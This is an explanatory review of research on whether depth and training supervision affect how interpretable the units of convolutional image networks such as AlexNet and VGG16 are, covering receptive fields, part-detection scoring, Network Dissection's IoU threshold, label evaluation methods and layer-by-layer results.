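# Whether depth and supervision change how interpretable the units of a convolutional network are

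## Units, depth and supervision in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network processes images through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one below it. Its designers decide how many layers it has and how they connect. Training then adjusts the layers' numerical weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a large collection of photographs. Nobody specifies what the intermediate layers should compute, but researchers have found components inside trained networks that respond strongly to familiar things, such as wheels, heads or grass, that no training label had marked.

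Researchers call the appearance of interpretable units emergence. It might be more common in networks with more layers, and in those trained on labels that carry more information about what the images contain. Most direct comparisons date from 2014 to 2018 and concern the leading networks of those years. In this literature, "depth" has two meanings and "supervised" has several.

### What a unit is

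A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The layer places a filter over one patch of its input, multiplies each weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter by a fixed step, the stride, and repeats the calculation until the filter has covered the whole input. Each filter's sums form a new grid. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the steps that usually follow. A rectifier replaces negative sums with zero. Pooling, where the design includes it, shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and an optional normalisation step rescales the responses across filters. The next layer takes the resulting grids as its input. After the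 convolutional layers, older designs have a few fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, and a last step that converts scores into class probabilities.

A unit is one output channel of a convolutional layer, consisting of one filter and the grid of responses it produces for an image. The grid is the unit's activation map, and each number in it is an activation. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) by Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari uses the terms "filter" and "feature map" instead. In AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet recognition challenge in 2012, the first layer has 96 units with filters 11 pixels wide, and it turns one photograph into 96 maps of 55 by 55 activations. The fifth layer has 256 units with maps of 13 by 13. A filter applies the same weights at every position, so a unit that responds to wheels does so wherever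 a wheel appears in the photograph, and the high values in its map show roughly where the wheel is. Researchers can therefore compare the map with outlines that people have drawn around objects.

An activation in AlexNet's first layer depends on a square of 11 by 11 pixels, and nothing outside that square can change it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the receptive field of a unit in just this way, as the region of the input on which its value depends. The region widens from layer to layer, because each filter combines activations that already cover several pixels each. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width after L layers:

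r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁, with the sum running over l = 1 to L

Here kₗ is the filter width of layer l, each s is a stride, and pooling steps count as layers. AlexNet's first filter is 11 pixels wide. The pooling step after it spans three neighbouring activations, which lie four pixels apart, so it adds 2 × 4 = 8 pixels and widens the receptive field to 19. This pooling step has a stride of two, so its outputs lie eight pixels apart, and the next filter, which is five wide, adds 4 × 8 = 32. Each layer adds to the field, and each stride multiplies the amount that later layers add. By the last pooling step the field is 195 pixels wide, most of the width of a 224-pixel image.

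How much of that area counts in practice is a separate matter, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured. For each unit they took the images that excited it most, covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels at about 5,000 positions per image, and recorded where the covering changed the activation. Their figures for an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, with fields in pixels along one side, are these:

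| Stage | Units | Activation map | Theoretical field | Measured field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, after pooling | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 | 17.8 |
| Second layer, after pooling | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 | 37.4 |
| Third layer | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 | 52.1 |
| Fourth layer | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 | 60.0 |
| Fifth layer, after pooling | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 | 72.0 |

The gap between the last two columns grows with every row. Luo and colleagues explain that a pixel at the centre of the field influences the unit along many more paths through the layers than a pixel at the edge. In the simplest case, with filters two pixels wide and all weights equal, the number of paths is a binomial coefficient, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. In a plain stack of n equal layers, the theoretical field grows in proportion to n, but the effective field grows only in proportion to √n. Even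 so, a field of 72 pixels can cover a fair-sized wheel or face, while one of 18 pixels usually cannot. Field size alone is therefore a reason to expect object detectors late in a network, whatever the training task.

### Two meanings of depth

Depth can mean layer position, which is a layer's distance from the input within one network, or network depth, which is the total number of layers. Comparing AlexNet's second layer with its fifth varies layer position, while comparing AlexNet's last convolutional layer with that of a 152-layer network varies network depth. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) observed more object and scene detectors at the higher layers of several networks, and concluded that "higher network depth" encourages such concepts to emerge. The conclusion may be true, but it does not follow from that observation,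 because the number of detectors could rise from the first layer to the last in every network and still end at the same level in all of them.

Layers with the same number can be at different relative depths in different networks. AlexNet's third convolutional layer has two more above it. VGG16 has 16 layers, with the convolutional ones grouped into five blocks, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues point out that its third block has six convolutional layers above it.

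Width is the number of units in a layer. It matters here because several studies count how many different concepts a layer's units match, and a layer with 512 units has twice as many chances to match one as a layer with 256. Parameter count is a separate measure, the total number of weights. If each of the 256 filters in AlexNet's fifth layer spans all 384 maps below, the layer has 3 × 3 × 384 × 256 weights, or about 885,000. The first fully connected layer, with 9,216 inputs and 4,096 outputs, has about 38 million weights but produces no activation maps. Removing it would eliminate most of the network's parameters but no convolutional units.

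Accuracy is harder to separate from depth, because networks became more accurate as they became deeper. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, improved significantly on earlier designs by using 16 and 19 layers with weights. If a deeper network has more interpretable units, the cause may be the extra layers or whatever made the network better at its task. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues raise this difficulty about their own comparison. However, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, constructed layers with equal discriminative power but very unequal interpretability, so these two properties can vary separately. The amount of computation is not a reliable measure of accuracy either. Araujo and colleagues note that VGG16 needs 27 times as much arithmetic as MobileNet, a compact later design, but is only slightly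 more accurate.

### The networks and the photographs

Five designs recur in the comparisons. AlexNet has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. VGG16 has thirteen convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and all its filters are 3 by 3 pixels. GoogLeNet applies filters of several sizes side by side and joins their outputs. ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers, which made networks of 152 layers trainable. DenseNet passes each layer's output to all later layers in the same block, and the version in these studies has 161 layers.

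No two of these networks differ only in number of layers. AlexNet and VGG16 also differ in filter size and in width, with 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 512 in VGG16's. Araujo and colleagues calculated a theoretical receptive field of 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG16 and 1,507 for ResNet-152, which is several times the width of the image. However, Luo and colleagues found that shortcuts like ResNet's make the effective receptive field smaller. Ranking these networks by interpretability therefore compares whole designs, and showing the effect of depth requires a separate argument.

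The studies use three training collections. The version of ImageNet they share has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object categories, with one label per photograph. Places contains scenes such as kitchens and coasts, and has two editions, one with 2.4 million images in 205 categories and the other with 1.6 million in 365. PASCAL VOC is far smaller, but its annotators drew a box around each instance of 20 kinds of object.

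### What the labels tell the network

Supervision level is how much information the training labels give about what is in an image.

An annotator can draw a box around a car in a photograph and label it "car". In detection finetuning, engineers take a network already trained on ImageNet labels, crop photographs to such boxes, stretch each crop to a fixed size and continue training on the crops. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues observe that, besides locating the car, the box gives all cars a common frame, so wheels appear at about the same place and scale in each crop, which ought to make parts easier to learn.

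An ImageNet label such as "car" gives the object's category but not its location in the image. If asphalt helps distinguish cars from boats, the network will learn to use the asphalt too. A Places label such as "street" covers only the scene, though a car is decent evidence of a street. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) gives a similar case in which the scene categories include airfield, hangar and runway, but airplanes have no label and some images in those categories contain no airplane.

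A caption such as "a red car outside a bakery" names several things and a relation between them, in free wording and without marking where they are in the image. A hashtag such as #roadtrip is free for the researcher, but the photographer chooses it, and it may fit the picture loosely or hardly at all. Self-supervision uses no human labels and takes the correct answer from the photograph itself. For example, a program removes the colour and trains the network to restore it, or cuts the picture into tiles and trains the network to put them back in order.

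These supervision regimes cannot all be ranked on a single scale. A box gives more information about this car than the label "car", which gives more than the label "street". But a caption is richer than "car" in some respects and less dependable in others, and "street" may be a better label than "car" for someone interested in pavements and shopfronts.

"Weakly supervised" is the most confusing phrase, because the same labels can be full supervision for one purpose and weak supervision for another. Zeiler and Fergus describe their networks, trained on ImageNet labels, as fully supervised, which is correct for classification because the labels are the answers the network has to give. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained a similar network on the same sort of labels but used it to locate objects in pictures. They called this weakly supervised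 because the training included no bounding boxes. Their method had an error rate of 46.4 per cent in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which used stronger supervision. Zhou and colleagues (2014), who trained their own network only on scene labels, counted training on object categories as object-level supervision.

All of these regimes supervise object parts only weakly. Neither the box nor the labels "car" and "street" identify the wheels, and even if a caption mentioned a wheel, nothing would link the word to a region of the picture. Some datasets do annotate parts. PASCAL-Part, for example, adds outlines of heads, legs, wheels and other parts to PASCAL VOC images. Researchers use these annotations after training to test whether any unit matches a part.

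### Where the question came from

The early evidence consisted of images showing the patterns that activated individual units. To produce them, Zeiler and Fergus took a trained network, set all but one of the activations in a layer to zero, and ran the layer's operations backwards down to the pixels. They did this for the nine strongest activations of each unit in a random subset from each layer. The images showed corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards and dogs in the fifth. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer unit appeared to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that the unit was responding to the grass behind the objects.

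One experiment covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and measured how similarly a layer's responses changed across the photographs. Lower scores mean more similar changes. In the fifth layer, the scores were 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose and 0.107 for random regions. In the seventh layer, this difference almost disappeared. The result suggests that something in the fifth layer tracks eyes and noses, but the experiment measured all the layer's responses together and used only five dogs.

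Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues trace the idea that parts emerge to both this work and that of Simonyan and colleagues, and object that it came from looking at some responses on a few images. The objection is fair, because nine strong activations show what a unit responds to at its peak, but not how often it responds to something else or how many dog faces it misses. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, adds that the people who interpret such pictures are typically the inventors of the method.

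The attribution to Simonyan and colleagues is also rather loose, because they did not examine individual units in the convolutional layers. They generated images that maximise the score of a whole class, and mapped which pixels of a given photograph influence that score most. If a dog's head is highlighted in such a map, heads matter to the class "dog", but their detection could be spread over fifty units, none of which responds to heads in particular.

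One hypothesis is that deeper networks have more interpretable units. Bau and colleagues wrote in 2017 that deeper architectures "appear to allow greater interpretability". More layers give a network more steps in which to combine curves into wheels and wheels into cars. But ordinary training rewards only correct answers, and a network can give those without devoting any unit to wheels.

The second hypothesis is that richer supervision produces more such units. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues expected parts to emerge less in networks trained with image labels than with bounding boxes, and least with scene labels, because sky and water are often enough to recognise a beach. Zhou and colleagues had argued in 2014 that scenes are made up of objects, such as the bed, lamp and cabinet in a bedroom, so training with scene labels is a promising way to obtain detectors of whole objects. These expectations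 can both be right, since one concerns parts and the other objects. Whether either is right depends on what counts as a match between a unit and a concept, which the early pictures did not define.

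## How a unit is matched to a concept

A unit produces only a grid of numbers. Before calling it a wheel detector, researchers have to decide which numbers count as a response, which photographs to examine and how many mistakes to allow. Different decisions give different counts of detectors for the same network. Most of the comparisons of depth and supervision use either a 2016 procedure that scores units against boxes around object parts or a 2017 procedure that scores them against outlines of more than a thousand concepts.

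### Units as part detectors

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues took their parts from the PASCAL-Part dataset. They merged labels that differed only in position, such as front-left and back-left wheels, and dropped parts that were very small or had very few examples. This left 105 parts from 16 kinds of object, with a box around each example. Their main network was an AlexNet finetuned for object detection. For each part, they gave the network only crops of the object it belongs to, so the test for cow heads used only crops of cows.

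Every local maximum in a unit's activation map, a value higher than its neighbours, counts as a detection, however low it is, and its activation is the detection's score. The receptive field gives a poor first estimate of the location, because in the fifth layer it is a square that covers most of the object, while legs are narrow and ears are small. A linear regressor for each pair of unit and part corrects this estimate. It predicts the centre, width and height of the part's box from the maximum's position and the nine activations in the 3 by 3 neighbourhood around it. The researchers fitted the regressor to maxima whose receptive fields were centred inside an annotated part, and gave strong activations more weight.

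After deleting duplicates, they compared each predicted box with the annotated ones. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two regions share, divided by the total area they cover. They counted a detection as correct if its IoU was at least 0.4, which two boxes of equal size reach when they share about 57 per cent of their area. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the part's instances that the detector finds. To compute average precision (AP), they ranked the detections by score, strongest activation first, and averaged precision over the levels of recall. AP runs from 0 to 100, and mAP is its mean over the 105 parts.

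The regressor raised mAP from 6.1 to 19.0 when each part was matched to its best single fifth-layer unit. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues defend its use by arguing that a unit which responds at the same place relative to every wheel does respond to wheels, even if its receptive field is far bigger than a wheel. That seems reasonable, but the regressor can also exploit the standard layout of the crops. The best first-layer unit for cow torsos, whose receptive field is 11 pixels wide, had an AP of zero without regression and 43.1 with it. For the body of a bottle, the best first-layer unit reached 73.0. Since no filter can recognise a torso from 11 pixels, the more likely explanation is that the torso fills most of a cropped cow, so a large box near the middle is usually right.

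High scores for large parts are therefore weak evidence. Across all parts, the correlation between size and AP was 0.7. Bicycle wheels and people's heads are a better test. Between the best first-layer unit and the best fifth-layer unit, AP rose from 14.2 to 57.1 for wheels and from 6.6 to 58.2 for heads. The layout of the crop is the same for both layers, so it cannot explain the difference.

### Combining units

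If one unit responds to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle, neither alone would find most wheels. The 256 units of the fifth layer allow 2²⁵⁶ combinations, too many to try, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues searched them with a genetic algorithm. It started with 200 random combinations of about five units each and scored each combination by the AP of its pooled detections. It then selected the better ones, swapped units between them, added or removed some at random, and repeated the cycle for 100 generations.

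The resulting combinations had 19 units on average and raised mAP from 19.0, the score of the single best unit, to 24.2. Pooling the same number of individually best units gave a slightly lower score of 18.8, because they tended to detect the same instances but each added its own false alarms. Pooling all 256 gave 9.2. The gain varied widely by part. No combination improved on the best single unit for people's heads, but 49 units together reached 46.3 for the body of an aeroplane, compared with 29.3 for the best one.

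Ten runs of the algorithm for car wheels gave almost exactly the same AP, so the result depends little on chance in the search. Overfitting is more of a concern, since the researchers scored the detectors on photographs from the network's own training set. They did this to give parts every chance to emerge, so the figures are best read as upper estimates. They counted a part as emerging if its best fifth-layer combination exceeded 30 AP, a threshold they call generous, and 34 of the 105 parts passed.

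### Asking people to name the pattern

Because a list of annotated parts is incomplete, it can show how many of those parts have a detector, but not how many units respond to parts in general. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore used human annotators to identify what the units respond to. For each fifth-layer unit and each kind of object, an annotator looked at the ten crops of that object that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted. If the highlighted regions covered the same concept in at least seven of the ten crops, the annotator classified the concept as a part, background or something else, and typed its name. With 256 units and 16 kinds of object, there were 4,096 questions. Two expert annotators shared the work, and they chose the same type of answer on 79 per cent of the questions that both answered.

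On average, 7 per cent of the units, or about 18, matched a part of the object in question. Another 3 per cent matched background such as grass or road, and 10 per cent matched something else, most often a colour or texture, but also a piece of a part or a group of parts. 78 per cent showed no systematic pattern, and the annotators were unsure about the few that remained.

The 7 per cent figure is an average over kinds of object, so a unit that responds only to wheels counts as a part unit for cars but not for cats. The share of units that match a part of at least one object must be higher. Some units also respond to different parts in different objects. One responded to wheels in images of cars, legs in images of cows and paws in images of cats. Later researchers call such a unit polysemantic because it responds strongly to several unrelated things, though Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues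 allow that wheels, legs and paws may share some property that people do not notice.

Zhou and colleagues asked the question differently in 2017 and got almost the opposite result: people found 194 of the 256 fifth-layer units of a scene-trained AlexNet interpretable, or 76 per cent. Raters saw the image patches that activated each unit most strongly overall, rather than its top crops for one kind of object, and any sort of description was enough. The networks were also trained differently, so the two percentages cannot be compared directly. But a lamp unit would easily pass if raters saw the lamps that activate it most strongly, and would probably fail if they saw only its top ten horses.

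### Three counts for one network

Even with the network and the list of parts held fixed, the number of parts that emerge depends on the criterion. These are the results of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues for the fifth layer of their detection-finetuned AlexNet:

| Criterion | What it tests | Images examined | Penalty for false alarms | Parts that emerge, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP above 30 | Best combination of units | All crops of the object | Yes | 34 |
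| Recall above 50 per cent | Best combination of units | All crops of the object | No | 71 |
| People name the part | Single units | Ten strongest crops per object | Hardly any | 59 |

The gap between 34 and 71 comes from false alarms. For at least 37 parts, some combination of units detects more than half the instances but also responds so often elsewhere that its AP stays at 30 or below. The human test yields more parts than AP because it is easier to pass. It covers only the ten strongest activations, does not count the instances a unit misses, and does not require the active region to fit the part closely.

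Conversely, annotators named only 24 of the 34 parts that passed by AP. Eight of the other ten reflect differences in vocabulary. Four are animal torsos, for which the annotators preferred "belly" or "back", and four are views of a vehicle, such as the left side of a bus, which hardly anyone would call a part. By contrast, the 35 parts that annotators named but that failed by AP reflect a real difference between what a unit does at its peak and what it does in general.

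Whether a unit counts as a "detector" depends on how strictly the term is defined. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) takes the strict view. It compares several measures of selectivity on the same AlexNet units and finds that they disagree, with some giving misleadingly high values. The most selective units missed many examples of their object or responded to many other things, and often did both. The same was true of units in VGG16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work had described as object detectors. The paper concludes that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, which follows if a detector must classify objects reliably by itself. The units can still be selective, however, and a weak but real preference for wheels, for example, is enough to compare networks if every network is tested the same way.

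### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues designed Network Dissection to be such a test. Once the images have labels, it needs no regressor, training or people, and it applies to any convolutional layer. The images come from Broden, which the researchers assembled from five existing datasets, including PASCAL-Part. Broden covers 1,197 concepts in six categories: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most concepts have pixel-level labels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The average colour has 59,250 images, but the average object has 491 and the average scene has 38.

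For each unit k, the procedure runs all of Broden through the network and finds the value Tₖ that only 0.5 per cent of the unit's activations exceed. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the image by interpolation and marks the pixels where the value is at least Tₖ. For image x, these pixels form the mask Mₖ(x), and the pixels with the label c form the mask L꜀(x). The score of the unit for the concept is:

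IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

The bars denote a pixel count, and both sums run over the images that have at least one label in the same category as c. Because the formula adds up pixels before dividing, it gives one score for the whole collection, and a large car in the foreground affects that score more than a distant one. If the IoU exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. A unit that exceeds this threshold for several concepts is labeled only with the highest-scoring one.

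An example with invented numbers shows how demanding this is. Suppose a unit is active on 50,000 pixels, cars cover 200,000 pixels, and the two regions overlap on 10,000. The union is 50,000 + 200,000 − 10,000 = 240,000 pixels, so the IoU is 10,000 / 240,000, or about 0.042. The unit therefore counts as a car detector, although 80 per cent of its active pixels lie outside cars and it misses 95 per cent of the car pixels. If the overlap were 9,000 pixels, the IoU would be 0.037 and the unit would not count as one. If every active pixel lay on a car, the IoU would still be only 50,000 / 200,000 = 0.25.

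Bau and colleagues measure a whole layer by counting the different concepts that at least one of its units matches. They call this count the number of unique detectors. Ten units that all match cars add only one to it, so the count depends on the variety of concepts matched as well as the layer's width.

### How low is 0.04?

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as surprisingly low and notes that Bau and colleagues do not explain it. Even the best units they display reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and in ResNet, their most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off for any concept. About three quarters of the concepts have no matching unit.

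Part of the explanation is that the IoU cannot exceed the ratio between the share of pixels on which the unit is active and the share the concept covers, with the smaller share divided by the larger. If a unit is active on 0.5 per cent of the pixels, its IoU with a concept that covers 5 per cent is at most 0.1, and a concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent cannot reach the threshold of 0.04. An IoU of 0.04 can therefore be a poor match for one concept and nearly the best possible match for another. These limits are approximate, because a unit may be active on more or less than 0.5 per cent of the pixels in the images that count for a given category.

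The cut-off can also be compared with chance. Two unrelated regions would have an IoU of roughly pq / (p + q − pq), which is never more than q, or 0.005. The cut-off is at least eight times what chance would produce for one concept. However, Network Dissection keeps the best match among more than a thousand concepts for each unit, which makes an accidental match more likely.

Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks rank. This supports using the counts to rank networks, but it isn't evidence that any particular unit's label is correct. A statement such as "this layer contains 30 object detectors" means little without the cut-off.

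The other threshold, the top 0.5 per cent of activations, restricts the test to a unit's strongest responses. La Rosa and Gilpin's *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes it as still the common choice. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) instead proposes dividing a unit's activations into several ranges and labelling each one. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) applies that method and finds that the quality of the labels gives no reason to ignore the lower ranges. Masking weaker activations also changed the network's predictions, so the network uses them. However, the paper also finds that some labels for weak activations appear in networks with random weights, where they cannot reflect anything learned. Testing only the top 0.5 per cent probably produces fewer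 such labels, but it describes only a small part of what a unit does.

### Concepts missing from the list

A unit that responds to something outside Broden counts as uninterpretable, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. The human naming test suggests how much a list can leave out. Annotators named 29 parts missing from PASCAL-Part, including the spokes of a bicycle, the neck of a bottle and the grill of a car. Nine of the 29 belong to bicycles and bottles, for which PASCAL-Part labels the bicycle's wheel and the bottle's body but not the pieces of either.

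The gaps do not affect all layers equally. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 highlighted images for each unit of a scene-trained AlexNet and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had looked at the unit's top images. They limited the comparison to units that people had found interpretable:

| Layer | Interpretable units | Raters accept the human phrase | Raters accept the Network Dissection label |
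|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| Second | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| Third | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| Fourth | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| Fifth | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the first layer, raters rejected most of the automatic labels for units that people could describe well, apparently because Broden has too few words for simple patterns. In the fifth layer, Zhou and colleagues found that raters accepted 75 per cent of the labels for object units and 39 per cent of those for texture units. Sometimes both descriptions are defensible, as when the program labelled a fourth-layer unit "crosswalk" and a person described it as "horizontal lines". A count of unique detectors is likely to understate the interpretability of early layers more than that of late ones.

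Researchers have since loosened the vocabulary in two ways. One is to combine the listed concepts with logical operators, so that a unit can have a label such as "(cat OR car) AND white". This suits polysemantic units, which a single word describes badly. Because the number of possible formulas is enormous, programs usually use beam search, which extends only the few most promising formulas at each step. La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm guaranteed to find the best formula, and showed that 10 to 40 per cent of the earlier formulas were not the best when concepts overlapped. A better formula is not necessarily more informative, because, as *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* points out, adding terms can raise the IoU artificially. Results for combined labels are therefore not comparable with those for Network Dissection's single words.

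The other way is to replace the human outlines with outlines from a program that can segment images for any word. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) tried three such programs. For one range of activations, the average IoU was 0.107, 0.145 or 0.165, depending on the program, compared with 0.152 for human annotations. These differences are as large as many differences between networks, but they come entirely from the outlines and the available words, because the units were the same each time.

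### Testing the labels

For a long time, most studies checked a unit's label as Bau and colleagues had, by showing people the images that activate the unit most and asking whether the label fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) used two simple checks to test this practice and 17 other ways to score a label. Both start with a concept that describes a unit well. The first randomly deletes half of the concept's positive labels, which makes it too narrow. The second adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases.

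Their example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on six pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The three pictures that activate it all show animals, so checking only the top images gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet". IoU gives "pet" a score of 1 but "animal" only 0.5, because it also counts the three animals that leave the unit inactive. In experiments on real units, checking only the highly active inputs never detected that a concept had been broadened. IoU fell in 94 per cent of cases when the concept was narrowed and in almost 100 per cent when it was broadened. IoU was one of five measures that passed, along with correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve.

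This supports Network Dissection's formula but casts doubt on the human check used to validate it and on the naming test of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, both of which are biased towards broad concepts. Passing the checks is only a minimum requirement, however. When Oikarinen and colleagues compared measures on units whose correct label they knew, such as the output unit for a class, correlation scored 0.88 out of 1 and IoU scored 0.81. They suggest that a fixed threshold discards useful information, and that no single threshold suits every unit.

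A second line of work tests labels on newly generated images. In *CoSy* (2024), Kopf, Bommer and colleagues feed a label to an image generator and measure how often the resulting pictures activate the unit more than ordinary photographs do. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For output units, the correct class names scored 0.98 or 0.99 and random names slightly below 0.5, so the method can tell good labels from bad ones. Scores varied widely between labelling methods. On the second-to-last layer of a 50-layer ResNet, labels from INVERT, which uses the classes of a labelled dataset, scored 0.96, while labels from MILAN, which writes free descriptions of the images that activate a unit most, scored 0.44. The test may be somewhat unfair to MILAN, because its labels include phrases like "white areas", which are hard to turn into a picture. Scores generally fell in lower layers for every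 method they tested.

A test that uses generated images cannot easily reveal that a unit's label is too narrow. If a unit that responds to all cats is labeled "black cat", pictures generated from that label will still activate it. Both of CoSy's scoring formulas failed the first check by Oikarinen and colleagues for this reason. CoSy is still used as a benchmark, for example in *LINE* (2026), which labels units with the help of a language model.

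People can judge labels properly if they see a fair sample of images, but this is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) that a full evaluation of one label would cost about 600 dollars. Their raters also made errors on about 13 per cent of images. For a concept that appears in 10 of 1,000 images, that rate would produce about 129 false sightings and 9 true ones. By choosing informative images and weighing several ratings against each other, the researchers cut the estimated cost of their study from 108,000 dollars to 720. The method that produced the best labels describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat. It outperformed newer methods based on language models. Historical counts of detectors depend on single-word labels, which evidently describe many units only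 roughly. Some researchers avoid labels and ask people to predict which of two images activates a unit more.

### Rotating a layer

All these tests rely on the assumption that single units are the right things to label. Earlier research had cast doubt on this by finding that random mixtures of units looked just as interpretable as the units themselves. If that were true, counting interpretable units would reveal nothing specific to units, because any other way of dividing up the layer would give equally interpretable parts.

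Bau and colleagues tested the idea by rotating a layer. At each position in the fifth layer of AlexNet, the activations of the 256 units can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A rotation describes the same arrangement of points with new axes. With just two units, one for wheels with activation w and one for grass with activation g, a rotation by 45 degrees produces (w + g)/√2 and (w − g)/√2. The first new unit responds equally to wheels and grass, while the activation of the second rises with wheels and falls with grass. No information is lost, because adding and subtracting the new values and dividing by √2 recovers w and g. In the experiment, each new unit was a random mixture of all 256 old ones.

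In an AlexNet trained on scenes, the fully rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors than the original. The count fell steadily as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors dropped in both, but by less in the ImageNet network, which had fewer to begin with.

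The rotation doesn't reduce what the network can do, because the next layer can reverse it and produce exactly the same outputs. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn from the rotated layer directly. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with 50.3 per cent accuracy on Places365 and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9 per cent with the original fifth layer and 51.7 per cent with the rotated one. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how interpretable a layer is.

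The test also helps to explain the earlier finding, because random mixtures can seem as good as units when judged by their top images, and the difference appears only when the test covers all the images. One mixture that Zhou and colleagues examined looked like a consistent head detector in its top images, but its IoU over the whole of Broden was lower than that of the best single unit. A fifth of the detectors survived rotation, which indicates how many concepts random directions will match at a cut-off of 0.04.

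The drop of 80 per cent shows that a network's own units are much easier to interpret than random mixtures of them. A plausible reason is that the rectifier acts on each unit separately, which gives the original axes a special role during training. But random mixtures are a weak baseline, and well-chosen ones may do better than single units, as the genetic algorithm's combinations did for many parts. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies Network Dissection to directions that a program searched for within a layer of Inception-v3, a successor of GoogLeNet. Two versions of its method matched 202 and 208 different concepts, while principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which activations vary most, matched only 50. Concepts can thus lie along directions that belong to no single unit, so a layer with few unique detectors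 may still represent other concepts by spreading them over many units.

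## Early and late layers of the same network

Comparing layers within one network is simpler than comparing networks, because the training images, labels and final accuracy are the same for every layer. The layers still differ in width and receptive field. Whether later layers are more interpretable depends largely on whether the test covers only parts and objects or anything people can name.

### Part detection in AlexNet's five layers

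In Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' detection-finetuned AlexNet, part detection improves on average with every layer. The two mean columns below give the mean AP over all 105 parts, and each of the last three columns gives the AP of the best single unit for one part.

| Layer | Units | Mean, best single unit | Mean, best combination | Person's head | Bicycle wheel | Cat's eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
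| First | 96 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 6.6 | 14.2 | 0.6 |
| Second | 256 | 12.4 | 14.4 | 8.7 | 41.4 | 10.4 |
| Third | 384 | 16.5 | 19.1 | 33.8 | 49.2 | 10.8 |
| Fourth | 384 | 17.8 | 21.1 | 44.9 | 60.0 | 3.8 |
| Fifth | 256 | 19.0 | 24.2 | 58.2 | 57.1 | 4.3 |

Width does not explain the rise. The second and fifth layers both have 256 units, but their best combinations reach 14.4 and 24.2. The fifth layer also outperforms the fourth, which has 384 units. Combining units adds 0.6 points in the first layer, 3.3 in the fourth and 5.2 in the fifth, even though the fifth-layer combinations average 19 units and the fourth-layer ones 25. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues infer that late layers devote several units to different appearances of the same part.

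How detection changes from layer to layer depends on the part. No unit in the first two layers detects a person's head well, and the big improvement comes in the third. Detection of bicycle wheels already reaches 41.4 in the second layer, perhaps because detecting a large circle takes little more than joining edges into a curve. The best single wheel unit is in the fourth layer, although a combination of 16 fifth-layer units does slightly better. Detection of cats' eyes is poor in every layer, but it peaks in the second and third and then declines, so later layers are not better for every part.

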